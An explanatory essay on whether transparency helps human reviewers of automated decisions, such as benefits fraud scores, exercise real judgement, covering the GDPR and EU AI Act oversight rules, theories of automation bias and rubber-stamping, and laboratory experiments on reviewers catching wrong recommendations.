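# Human review of automated decisions: whether transparency leads reviewers to use their judgement

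## What transparency gives a reviewer, and what it leaves open

In human review of automated decisions, a person approves, changes or rejects what a computer system proposes. Welfare offices, courts, police forces, child protection services, and many employers and lenders work this way. The hope is to combine a machine's consistency with a person's ability to notice unusual cases. Lawmakers often add a second safeguard, transparency, which means telling people that an organisation uses the system, how it works, or why it produced a particular result.

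Review and transparency each allow someone to think independently about a case, but it takes evidence to show whether anyone does.

### One file out of fifty

In an invented but ordinary case, a benefits officer starts her day with fifty files in her queue. Each concerns someone who receives housing support and carries a fraud score from 0 to 100. Her office expects her to clear the queue by evening. If she works seven and a half hours without a break, she has nine minutes per file.

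The eleventh file has a score of 87 and a proposal to suspend payment. The system lists two reasons under the score: the address on the claim does not match the tax register, and the claimant's declared income fell by half in March. The officer checks both, and both are true. She has seen fraud that looked like this, and she signs the proposal, which stops the payment.

A new tenancy agreement appears six pages further into the file, followed by a letter from an employer who cut the claimant's hours. The claimant had moved house and lost half her wages. Anyone in the office could have understood both documents in a couple of minutes.

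Nobody hid anything from the officer, and the listed reasons were accurate. But reasons of this kind show only what affected the score, and in this file the score left out the information that mattered.

In this case, the officer is the *reviewer*, the person who must approve, change or reject an automated recommendation before or after it takes effect. The claimant is the *affected person*. A *recommendation* is any score, rank, flag, classification or proposed decision that a system gives a reviewer, and an *explanation* is a statement, shown to either of them, of what led the system to it. The officer made a *commission error* when she acted on a wrong recommendation. If a real fraudster had scored 4 and she had approved the file because of that score, she would have made an *omission error*, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *Automation bias*, which means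 following a system's output instead of checking other available evidence, can cause either error.

*Capacity for judgement* means having the information, skill, time and authority to reach one's own view of a case. *Exercise of judgement* means examining the case and letting that examination settle the outcome. *Rubber-stamping* means formally approving a decision without an examination that could have changed it.

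The officer had the file, knew how to read it, and had the authority to say no under her job description. She had time to read any one of the fifty files to the end, but not all of them. So she failed to use the capacity she had to review the eleventh file, but her employer had not given her enough capacity to review the whole day's files. If time is the problem, the office needs shorter queues. If she would have signed just as quickly with ten files on her desk, shorter queues will do little, and the office might try *cognitive forcing*, a procedure that makes reviewers think for themselves, for example by recording their own view before they see the score. An explanation supplies information, which is one of the four ingredients of capacity, but it does not give the reviewer more time.

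Suppose the system is right about 98% of files and the officer knows it. The best use of her time may then be to look quickly at most files and spend the minutes she saves on the unusual ones. She should be judged on *appropriate reliance*, which means following recommendations when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Deferring to a good system can meet that standard, so a long run of approvals does not prove that anything went wrong.

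### Two routes from information to a better decision

Information could have saved the claimant's payment in two ways. The officer reviewing the case could have read the system's reasons, compared them with the rest of the file, found the tenancy agreement and rejected the recommendation. Or the claimant could have learned that a system played a part, seen that the supposed warning sign was her change of address, and objected. The law supports this second route with *information rights*, which entitle an affected person to be told that a system was used, how it worked or why it produced its result.

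The second route has a big advantage, because the claimant knows that she moved house and has only one file to check. An agency that expects objections might also take more care with its original decisions. But the claimant can usually object only after the payment has stopped. The legal scholar Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, adds that many people have neither the means nor the knowledge to ask for a human review, and that those who do ask can wait a long time for a remedy. Somebody also has to review the objection, and a reviewer with fifty objections to clear faces the original problem again, although the tenancy agreement is at least easier to find.

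### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, mostly supports the second route. Article 13 requires organisations to give people certain facts when they collect personal data from them, and Article 14 requires the same when the data come from elsewhere. Article 15 lets people request such facts later. Under all three, an organisation that makes automated decisions must disclose this and give meaningful information about the logic behind the decisions and what they are likely to mean for the person. Courts have since ruled on what that information must contain.

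Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a statute authorises. Where an exception applies, the person can generally still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The benefits officer signed the file, so her agency can argue that a human made the decision and that the article does not apply. The duty in Articles 13 to 15 to describe the logic covers "at least" the decisions that fall under Article 22, so the agency can argue that this duty does not apply either. The claimant might then lose both the protection and the information because an officer spent nine minutes on the file.

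Regulators anticipated that reviewers might simply approve automated decisions. Green quotes guidance from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK Information Commissioner's Office likewise wrote in 2020 that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has rubber-stamped it. This reading is sensible, but it makes the claimant's rights depend on how carefully the officer read the file, which the claimant cannot see.

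### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* sets out. A score that helps decide whether someone keeps her housing support would very probably fall under Annex III. Annex I covers AI in regulated products. The Act also distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the *deployer*, which uses it under its own authority (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In the example, the agency is the deployer.

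Three articles serve the first route, from information to reviewer:

- Under RGPD's copy of *Article 13*, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and it must come with clear and complete instructions.
- Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
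- Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers must give the job to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must also tell those people about the system.

Almost all of these requirements concern what a reviewer is able to do. A reviewer who understands the system, knows about automation bias and has the power to overrule the system meets them, whether or not she reads the full file. Neither article limits the number of files she handles in a day, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. The articles could be read as requiring more, since Article 14 calls for systems that people can "effectively" oversee and the "support" in Article 26 might include enough time.

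The provision that comes closest to requiring reviewers to use their judgement applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

None of these three articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all three. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The Omnibus also weakened an existing duty relevant to reviewers' skill. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy, only to support its development,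 as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. The wider legislative package also contains amendments to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the AI part became law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Article 86 supports the second route. In the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by a decision can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers nearly all of Annex III, provided the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a system's output, so an officer's signature does not remove the right, though it might prevent Article 22 from applying. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, notes that Article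 86 matters only where the GDPR does not already give the person a right to an explanation.

Article 86 was apparently not postponed with the rest. It is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not affect, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 should apply. On paper, the claimant's right to an explanation has taken effect sixteen months before the duty to give her reviewer training and authority.

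This is an inference from the article's position in the Act, and two other provisions complicate it. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III, so an agency could argue that Article 86 applies to no system before December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already in service before Chapter III starts to apply, unless their design changes significantly, and it gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply in any case. A benefits office with an old fraud model might claim that it doesn't have to explain its decisions until then. The European Parliament and Council did not explicitly resolve either point.

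### Forty-one policies and no definition

The European texts are fairly typical in what they leave vague. Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that mandate or guide human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by their central principle into three approaches.

Twenty laws and bills restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, many of them modelled on the GDPR. Green objects that governments mostly use algorithms with a human making the final decision, especially in high-stakes areas like criminal justice, so these restrictions miss many of the cases that cause public outcry. Agencies may also be tempted to add a superficial reviewer just to avoid the rule.

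Fourteen documents stress human discretion. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model scores calls about possible child neglect, the authorities emphasise that supervisors "have full discretion over call screening decisions". The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing on similar grounds, because judges could decide how much weight to give them. These documents establish only that reviewers have authority over the decision.

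The remaining seven ask for "meaningful" human input, but none defines the word precisely. Green identifies three recurring components in them: reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. The first two concern reviewers' capacity to judge. The third is the exercise of judgement, so the drafters clearly had that in mind, but they gave no standard for telling whether a particular review meets it.

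Green found his documents through searches, news stories and academic literature, and ten of the fourteen in the discretion group concern American risk assessment tools in two fields, criminal justice and child welfare. The proportions in his collection therefore can't be taken as proportions of the world's laws. He also worked from the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but the final Article 14 sets no threshold for "effectively" either, so his complaint still applies. His larger claim, that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them, depends on behavioural evidence rather than on the survey.

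### What would count as evidence of a gap

To show that reviewers do not always use the judgement they are capable of, a study has to find wrong recommendations that they could have caught but did not. The *override rate*, the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject, cannot show this by itself.

If five of the recommendations in the fifty files are wrong, and nothing in the file would reveal the mistake in two of them, a careful officer could catch three. An officer who signs everything has an override rate of zero, and one who overrides only those three has a rate of 6%. But an officer who rejects three correct recommendations on a hunch also has a rate of 6%, despite catching no mistakes and adding three. When the system makes no catchable errors, a careful officer and one who signs everything both have a rate of zero.

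A researcher needs to learn which recommendations were wrong from a source other than the system or the reviewer, and needs evidence that the reviewer could have caught the errors. One good way to get that evidence is to give the same file, without the score, to similar officers who have the same amount of time. If most of them find the tenancy agreement and continue the payment, while most of those who see the score of 87 suspend it, then the officers had the information, skill, time and authority they needed, and the score made the difference. If both groups miss the agreement, the office has a problem with its files or its queue, and removing the score will not fix it.

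## Theory: why a reviewer who could judge may not

If a researcher runs that comparison and finds that the score affected the officer's decision, the result doesn't show how. The officer may have stopped looking carefully because the system is usually right. She may have lacked the time to learn enough about the claimant to dispute the score, or she may have got into the habit of signing anything above 80. She may even have read the employer's letter, believed it, and signed anyway because that was safer for her.

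Engineers, economists and political scientists have worked out these possibilities in some detail, mostly for settings other than fraud scoring. The differences matter because a shorter queue would do little to help an officer who is afraid of blame.

### Attention

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses factories and aircraft in which a human operator oversees a process controlled by a computer. Designers tend to automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, usually monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited to monitoring. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Making operators keep a log is a classic way to force them to look, but people can write down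 numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer who signs fifty proposals a day could easily come to approve them in the same way, without taking in what they say.

Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs a control system because it does the work better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. She called this an impossible task. The operator can't follow the computer's calculations as fast as it makes them, and so can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is hard to see what standard the operator should apply.

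Reviewers who don't use their judgement may also gradually lose the ability to judge, because skills fade without use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that the next generation would not have this experience. Similarly, a benefits officer who spent ten years assessing claims from scratch may sense a problem in a file that a successor who has only ever approved scores might miss.

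The specific half-hour limit should not be applied to casework, because it comes from people watching for rare signals, whereas the officer must act on every file. If 4% of recommendations are wrong, she sees about two wrong ones a day. People also don't always defer to automation. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where management had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

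In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on automation bias and complacency, which researchers had mostly treated separately, and proposed one theory, based on attention, to explain both. Complacency means that people who monitor an automated task detect fewer of its faults than people who do the task by hand. It appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. This is understandable, since the manual tasks won't get done without attention and the automated one appears to be going fine.

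Divided attention can't fully explain automation bias, though. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found the bias in people with only a single task, such as interpreting a heart trace with computer assistance. It also notes two design features that Parasuraman and Manzey linked to more bias: the system recommends a specific action instead of just supporting the analysis, and users get no feedback about its confidence in each case. A proposal to suspend a payment has the first feature, and a fraud score may well have the second, because a score of 87 doesn't show how likely the score is to be right.

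### Overload and real authority

A reviewer can be attentive and still have little influence over the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A company's directors have formal authority over its executives, but the executives may have real authority if they know far more about the business.

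In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects that look identical until someone investigates. At least one project would be very bad for the superior, so picking blindly is worse for her than doing nothing. The subordinate investigates and learns what the projects are worth with probability *a*. The superior can investigate too, and she learns the same facts with probability *s*, but raising *s* costs her time and effort. If she learns the facts, she picks her own favourite. If she doesn't, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because his favourite is on average reasonably good for her too. Her expected payoff is:

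*s* × *B* + (1 − *s*) × *a* × *c* × *B* − cost of investigating

Here *B* is the value of her best project, and *c*, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite.

To illustrate the effect of overload, suppose *B* is 100, *a* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.9. If the superior manages to inform herself 60% of the time, the subordinate's proposal settles 32% of the decisions (0.4 × 0.8). If she gets so busy that she informs herself only 10% of the time, his proposal settles 72%. She can still overrule him, but she rarely knows enough to do so, and her payoff, not counting the effort of investigating, falls from 88.8 to 74.8.

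In this model, rubber-stamping is her best option given what she knows. The loss comes from projects she would have rejected if she had known more. The formula also shows why a good subordinate attracts little scrutiny. Raising *s* from 0 to 1 gains her *B* × (1 − *a* × *c*), which is 28 with the numbers above. If the subordinate is always informed and *c* is 0.98, the gain is only 2, so she has little reason to examine the project.

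In the benefits office, the officer corresponds to the superior and the scoring system to the subordinate. The system has no career to advance, but its developers may have built it to find fraud, while the agency also has a duty to pay people what they are owed. That difference would lower *c*.

Aghion and Tirole's argument in favour of overload does not apply to software. They argue that subordinates show more initiative when the boss is too busy to overrule them, and that in a sense the best organisations always run overloaded. A scoring model performs the same however busy its reviewer is, so an agency that overloads its reviewers loses control without gaining any initiative.

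A reviewer may also get involved too late to use her judgement. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the finished document before getting involved, and then usually have to accept it for lack of time. The officer is in a similar position, since she first sees the case when it already has a proposed outcome, and she has to clear her queue by evening.

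### Coping routines

The political scientist Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic account of how officials cope with too much work. Teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public have a good deal of discretion, but never enough time or resources to do the job as the rules require. So they develop routines. They sort people into rough categories, ration their attention, favour cases that are likely to go well, and lower their own standards. Lipsky argued that these routines effectively become the policy the public gets, whatever the law requires.

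Lipsky wrote decades before fraud scores became common, so applying his account to them takes a small inference. An officer who copes by sorting cases needs to decide quickly what kind of case she has, and a score of 87 lets her do that. She probably used other shortcuts before the system arrived, such as extra suspicion of the self-employed. It is therefore fairer to compare the score with those shortcuts than with a full reading of every file, which she never did.

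This account and the economists' both start from scarce time, but they differ on what happens when reviewers have more of it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior with more time investigates more, whereas here officers can keep following a routine after the shortage that led to it has ended. Lipsky also argued that demand for public services tends to rise to meet the supply, so hiring more officers might leave each of them about as busy as before.

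Routines are also selective, unlike blanket deference. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, examined 35 systematic reviews of AI in government and found some evidence that some bureaucrats follow an algorithm when it confirms what they already suspected. They call this the "just like I thought" phenomenon. An officer who thinks that people who move house are hiding something would then sign off a score of 87 for someone who had moved, but double-check a score of 4. The evidence is thin because little of this literature dealt with automation bias, which surprised Zerilli and colleagues.

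### Blame

If the officer overrules the system and the claimant turns out to be a fraudster, she will be held responsible for the mistake, but if she follows the system and the claimant turns out to be honest, she can cite the score to defend her decision.

This effect can be strong enough to make her sign a proposal that she believes is mistaken. Suppose that a wrong override brings her 10 units of trouble and a wrong approval brings her 3. After reading the employer's letter, she thinks there is a 70% chance that the recommendation is wrong. If she overrides it, she has a 30% chance of being wrong, so she can expect 3 units of trouble on average. If she signs, she has a 70% chance of being wrong but can expect only 2.1 units. With these invented numbers, she would have to be about 77% sure that the recommendation was wrong before an override made sense for her, compared with 50% if both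 mistakes brought her the same trouble.

There is some sign of this in practice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable but preferred to use them anyway because doing so reduced their personal and professional risk. Another of their examples is NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Doctors who want to depart from its recommendations are under pressure not to, because they may be flagged as "overprescribers" and, in the worst case, could lose their licence.

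Neither example measures how often a professional approved something they believed was wrong. The survey concerns a preference for using the tools, and someone can use a tool without obeying it. Zerilli and colleagues do report that some bureaucrats use an algorithm despite misgivings about it, as the blame account would suggest. But they also found officials who trusted an algorithm and didn't use it, which blame does not obviously explain.

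Paperwork, like fear, can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the system. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that if an organisation requires a long justification for every departure from the system and none for following it, disagreeing becomes the harder option, even where nobody is ever punished for it.

The asymmetry could also be reversed. If the agency audits wrongly stopped payments, or claimants learn enough about the score to contest it, a careless signature becomes riskier for the officer. What she is accountable for also matters. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which participants accountable for their overall performance or accuracy made fewer commission and omission errors, but those accountable only for a tracking task did not improve. An officer accountable for the number of files she clears is more like the second group.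 Only investigations of particular agencies can establish which targets officials faced and who took the blame.

### When a check is worth the minutes

A simple model puts the officer's time into numbers. She checks a recommendation when:

error rate × chance of detection × value of a catch > cost of the minutes spent

Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of recommendations are wrong, that a check detects a wrong one half the time, and that catching one, and so preventing a wrongful suspension, is worth 200 minutes of other work. The left side is then 0.04 × 0.5 × 200 = 4, so a check is worthwhile if it takes up to four minutes. The queue of fifty files gives the same answer, because checking every file for four minutes takes 200 minutes and catches one error on average, which is worth 200 minutes.

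| Situation | Error rate | Chance of detection | Value of a catch | Longest check that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4% | 50% | 200 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Workload doubles the value of each minute | 4% | 50% | 100 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Same workload, plus an explanation that improves detection | 4% | 60% | 100 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| Better system at the original workload | 1% | 50% | 200 minutes | 1 minute |

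When a heavier workload doubles the value of each minute, catching an error matters as much as before but justifies only half as many minutes of review. An explanation that raises the detection rate to 60% then restores 24 seconds, only a fifth of the review time that the workload removed.

The drop in checking in the last row is not bad news in itself, because fewer people suffer a wrong decision. If 4% of 100 files contain errors, an officer who checks every file catches two of the four errors and lets two through. If the error rate is 1%, an officer who checks nothing lets one through.

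An explanation can do much more if it shortens the check. Suppose a proper look through the file takes six minutes, which is too long to be worthwhile in any row of the table. If an explanation leads the officer straight to the tenancy agreement and cuts the check to ninety seconds, the check becomes worthwhile at both the normal and the doubled workload, even if her chance of detection stays at 50%. It still wouldn't be worthwhile with the 1% system.

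Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, suggests what such an explanation might contain. He writes about people who supervise AI agents that produce software, and argues that every consequential choice should come with the condition that would have changed it, stated so that a third party can test it. For the eleventh file, this might read "Suspend, unless the claimant has recently moved house", so the officer would know what to check. Lumbroso's supporting cases come mostly from his own projects, and he presents them as illustrations, not controlled evidence. He also cites earlier experiments on whether people decide better when an explanation gives them something to check.

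An explanation that is quick to verify may still not help a reviewer judge the recommendation. The officer could confirm the mismatched address in seconds, but that didn't help her tell whether the claimant had committed fraud. An explanation like that might make her more confident in the recommendation without making her more likely to detect an error.

The model treats every file alike, but a sensible officer would not. If she knows that 10% of recommendations about people with irregular incomes are wrong, checking those files for up to ten minutes is worthwhile, and she can skim some of the others. Her beliefs about error rates matter as much as the true rates. If she believes the rate is 1% when it is 4%, she will stop checking after one minute instead of four. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier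 models of reliance in which people similarly weigh how accurate they think the system is, how accurate they think they are, and what is at stake.

The value of a catch also depends on who sets it. If the claimant and the public would value it at 1,000 minutes, a check of up to twenty minutes is worth making. But if the officer never hears about the wrongful suspensions she approves, a catch may be worth very little to her. She could then act rationally on her own valuation and still check far less than the agency should want.

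### When the system is usually better than the reviewer

A serious objection to these explanations is that if the system is right more often than the officer, she may do best by following it, in which case there is no failure to explain.

The benefit of checking can disappear once the model includes the mistakes that checking introduces. If 4% of recommendations are wrong and an officer has a 50% chance of detecting each error, she fixes two wrong recommendations by checking 100 files. But if she also wrongly overturns 2% of the 96 correct ones, she adds 1.92 mistakes, which cancels almost all of the gain even before counting her time. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, wrongly overturning more than about 2.1% of the correct recommendations makes the results worse.

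Researchers who worry about automation bias accept that deferring to a system can be rational. Jovchevski and colleagues say it can be when the system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people can't verify or would take unreasonably long to verify. Zerilli and colleagues go further and recommend that organisations effectively bar human operators from interfering with a system's output where the system is clearly better.

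Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias, or faulty deference to a system. In *weak automation bias*, the reviewer follows the system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In *strong automation bias*, she has attended to that evidence but follows the system anyway, because she gives its output more weight than it deserves. An officer could show the weak form by never reading the tenancy agreement. She could show the strong form by reading it, concluding that the claimant is probably honest, and then deciding that the computer must be right.

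Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if a person with the expertise her role requires could, with her best effort, recognise that it contradicts the system. If design or workload makes the evidence unreasonably hard to reach, it is not accessible, and they don't count the resulting error as automation bias. They also exclude deference that comes from institutional incentives, as with the doctors who use NarxCare. By their definitions, an officer who approves wrong recommendations because her queue is impossible, or because she is afraid, does not have automation bias. This seems right, because training her to trust the computer less would not address the cause. But someone has to decide how many files a day is unreasonable, and they give no number.

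The weak form is easier to condemn. If the officer had a duty to look and two minutes to do it, and a two-minute look would have revealed the problem, Jovchevski and colleagues would call her failure to look negligence. But if she had good evidence that these particular files were almost never wrong, skipping the look may have been a reasonable use of her time, for the reasons in the model.

The strong form is more contentious, because a reviewer who changes her mind after hearing from a better-informed source is often doing the right thing. Jovchevski and colleagues rely partly on an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. Switching helped in 29 cases and hurt in 38,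 but the experiment did not control for how confident the experts were. A critic can say that an unsure expert was reasonable to trust the AI, even when it was wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply that confidence is irrelevant and that what matters is whether a person's reliance matches the system's actual abilities. This reply only partly works, because someone who follows an excellent system will sometimes make an error by following it, and the bad result doesn't prove that she trusted it too much.

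Their example of a loan officer is more convincing. He looks at an applicant with an unusual but legitimate pattern of income and tentatively judges her likely to repay. The system rates her as high-risk. He knows that its training data contained too few gig workers, but he follows it anyway because it has generally served him well. Here he is at fault whatever the applicant later does, because he had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case and let its general record outweigh it.

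A good overall record can mislead. Suppose a fraud score is right on 98% of ordinary files but on only 60% of files about people who have just moved house, which make up 5% of all files. It is then right about 96% of the time overall. If the benefits officer gets 80% of the house-moving files right on her own, she should use her own judgement on those and defer to the score on the rest. If she knows this, the score's overall accuracy does not justify deferring to it on the house-moving files too.

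Jovchevski and colleagues accept that a single mistake is no reason to abandon a reliable system. But a reviewer who repeatedly gives up correct judgements for incorrect recommendations, and whose trust never changes, is no longer responding to evidence.

Error rates cannot settle the disagreement over whether reviewers should defer to the system. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that in high-stakes decisions a reviewer owes the affected person reasons specific to their case, and that "the system is usually right" is not enough on its own. Zerilli and colleagues point out that UK law generally requires officials who hold a statutory discretion to consider the decision themselves, and not to restrict that discretion or delegate it to an outsider without permission. They think uncritical reliance on an algorithm probably breaches these principles. So an officer could make fewer wrong decisions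 by deferring and still fail in her duty.

If review exists only to reduce mistakes, a good enough system makes the reviewer unnecessary, and it would be more honest to remove her. But she needs time to form an answer if she is there so that somebody can answer for the decision. Zerilli and colleagues try to satisfy both aims by having the machine do the calculations and people handle the parts that need judgement. That would be hard to do with a single fraud score, which already combines calculation and judgement.

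### What each account predicts

Cut the officer's queue from fifty files to ten, and the accounts predict different things.

If overload was the problem, the reviewer should catch more errors fairly quickly, especially those that take several minutes to find. An explanation should help if it saves her time, but it could make things worse if it only adds another paragraph to read.

If the problem was attention, the shorter queue should help to the extent that other tasks were distracting her. She should still miss some errors in plain view, even when checking would take almost no effort, and such misses would be evidence for the attention account. She should also miss a larger share of them when errors are rare, but the cost model predicts this too, so that pattern alone cannot distinguish the two accounts.

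Coping routines should change more slowly. The officer might go on signing everything above 80 for months, and the office might fill her free time with new files before she stops. Her overrides should also cluster around particular kinds of claimants, matching the categories she already uses.

If the reviewer was afraid of blame, we would expect her to read and notice more but still sign almost as often as before. A researcher who asked her in confidence would find a gap between what she thinks and what she records. That gap should shrink if the agency drops the extra paperwork for overrides or starts holding officers responsible for wrongly stopping payments.

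If the reviewer's deference was rational, she should miss errors mainly on files where the system is better than she is, and she should overrule it where she knows it is weak. Removing her from review of the files where the system is better should then not make the decisions worse.

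## Laboratory experiments: how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations

In a laboratory, researchers can plant wrong recommendations, so they know which ones a reviewer should reject. An agency rarely knows this about its own files. Researchers can also remove the queue of waiting cases and the threat of blame, and see whether people still approve wrong recommendations.

### How to count a miss

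The method grew out of research on automation in fields such as aviation, and a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick is one of its starting points. According to *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022), participants in these early experiments had to choose which to believe when an automated aid disagreed with their other indicators.

Researchers measure commission errors as the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers follow, and omission errors as the share of unflagged problems that reviewers miss. Both measures include only cases where the other evidence shows the aid's mistake.

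Suppose an experimenter gives a benefits officer 100 files, in which 6 honest claimants have high fraud scores and 4 fraudsters have low ones. She suspends 3 of the 6 honest claimants and passes 3 of the 4 fraudsters. Her commission error rate is 50% and her omission error rate is 75%. If she handles the other 90 files correctly, her overall accuracy is still 94%.

The error rates also need a comparison group. Researchers have made quite different choices here, and some of their apparent disagreements come from that.

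### Heart sounds and a failing system

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with medical training to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system gave its own answer for each recording. The researchers told participants that the system had been right 96% of the time in validation, but they deliberately made it less accurate as the experiment went on. Nine of its ten answers were right in the first block of recordings, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone badly wrong.

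Half the participants saw the system's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave their own answer and rated their confidence, then saw the system's answer and could revise their own. Schlicker and colleagues expected this second procedure, called cognitive forcing, to help.

Average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants could be right only by disagreeing with the system. They therefore caught about 58% of the wrong recommendations, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

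Harder recordings don't explain the drop. The researchers had piloted the blocks to check that they were similarly difficult, and in the group that answered first, accuracy before seeing the recommendation did not fall significantly. From the second block onwards, people did worse with the system than participants did without it. This is close to the comparison a study of the benefits office would need. Some participants listened to the recording, entered the right answer and then changed it.

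Cognitive forcing did not prevent this. In the last block, the group that answered before seeing the system's answer scored 52.08%, against 64.58% for the group that saw it straight away. This 12.5-point gap amounts to one and a quarter recordings per person and could well be chance, since the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 7 points. The pattern across all four blocks did differ significantly between the groups. Still, it is safer to conclude that forcing failed to help here than that it did harm.

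One possible reason is that participants' confidence in their first answers dropped faster than their trust in the system, although those answers stayed about as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, as an exploratory interpretation, that the advertised 96% made people question their own judgement. Only 6 of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the system's decline unprompted, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

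This result looks like strong automation bias. Overload and fear probably don't explain it, because participants could replay each recording as often as they liked and take a break halfway through, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Inattention doesn't fit well either, since the group that answered first had also attended to the evidence. However, for the first ten recordings, it was sensible for an unsure listener to trust a system with a 96% record.

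In those first ten recordings, participants made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct recommendations. They scored 81.45%, while accepting every recommendation would have scored 90%. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how often they also rejected the one wrong one.

The study has several limits. Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, although experience made no detectable difference to the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so Schlicker and colleagues cannot exclude order effects. They also cannot separate the effect of the wrong answers in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. Participants saw no patient and had no other clinical information. Real systems also seldom fall from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases.

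### A label that the evidence contradicts

Participants in the trials that Schlicker and colleagues describe got no feedback on the right answer, so they could detect the system's failures only by listening. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed each physician 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and, unlike the participants in the earlier trials, immediately received feedback, learning whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug had the same effect in both groups.

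In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug raised every patient's chance of recovery from 20% to 70%. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients the system had labelled "highly sensitive" but only 56% of the others, so they withheld a useful drug from nearly half the patients with the less favourable label. They then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50. Their average rating was 51 for the patients with the less favourable label, which was about right, but 69.5 for the highly sensitive patients, which was too high.

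In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. The physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero for both.

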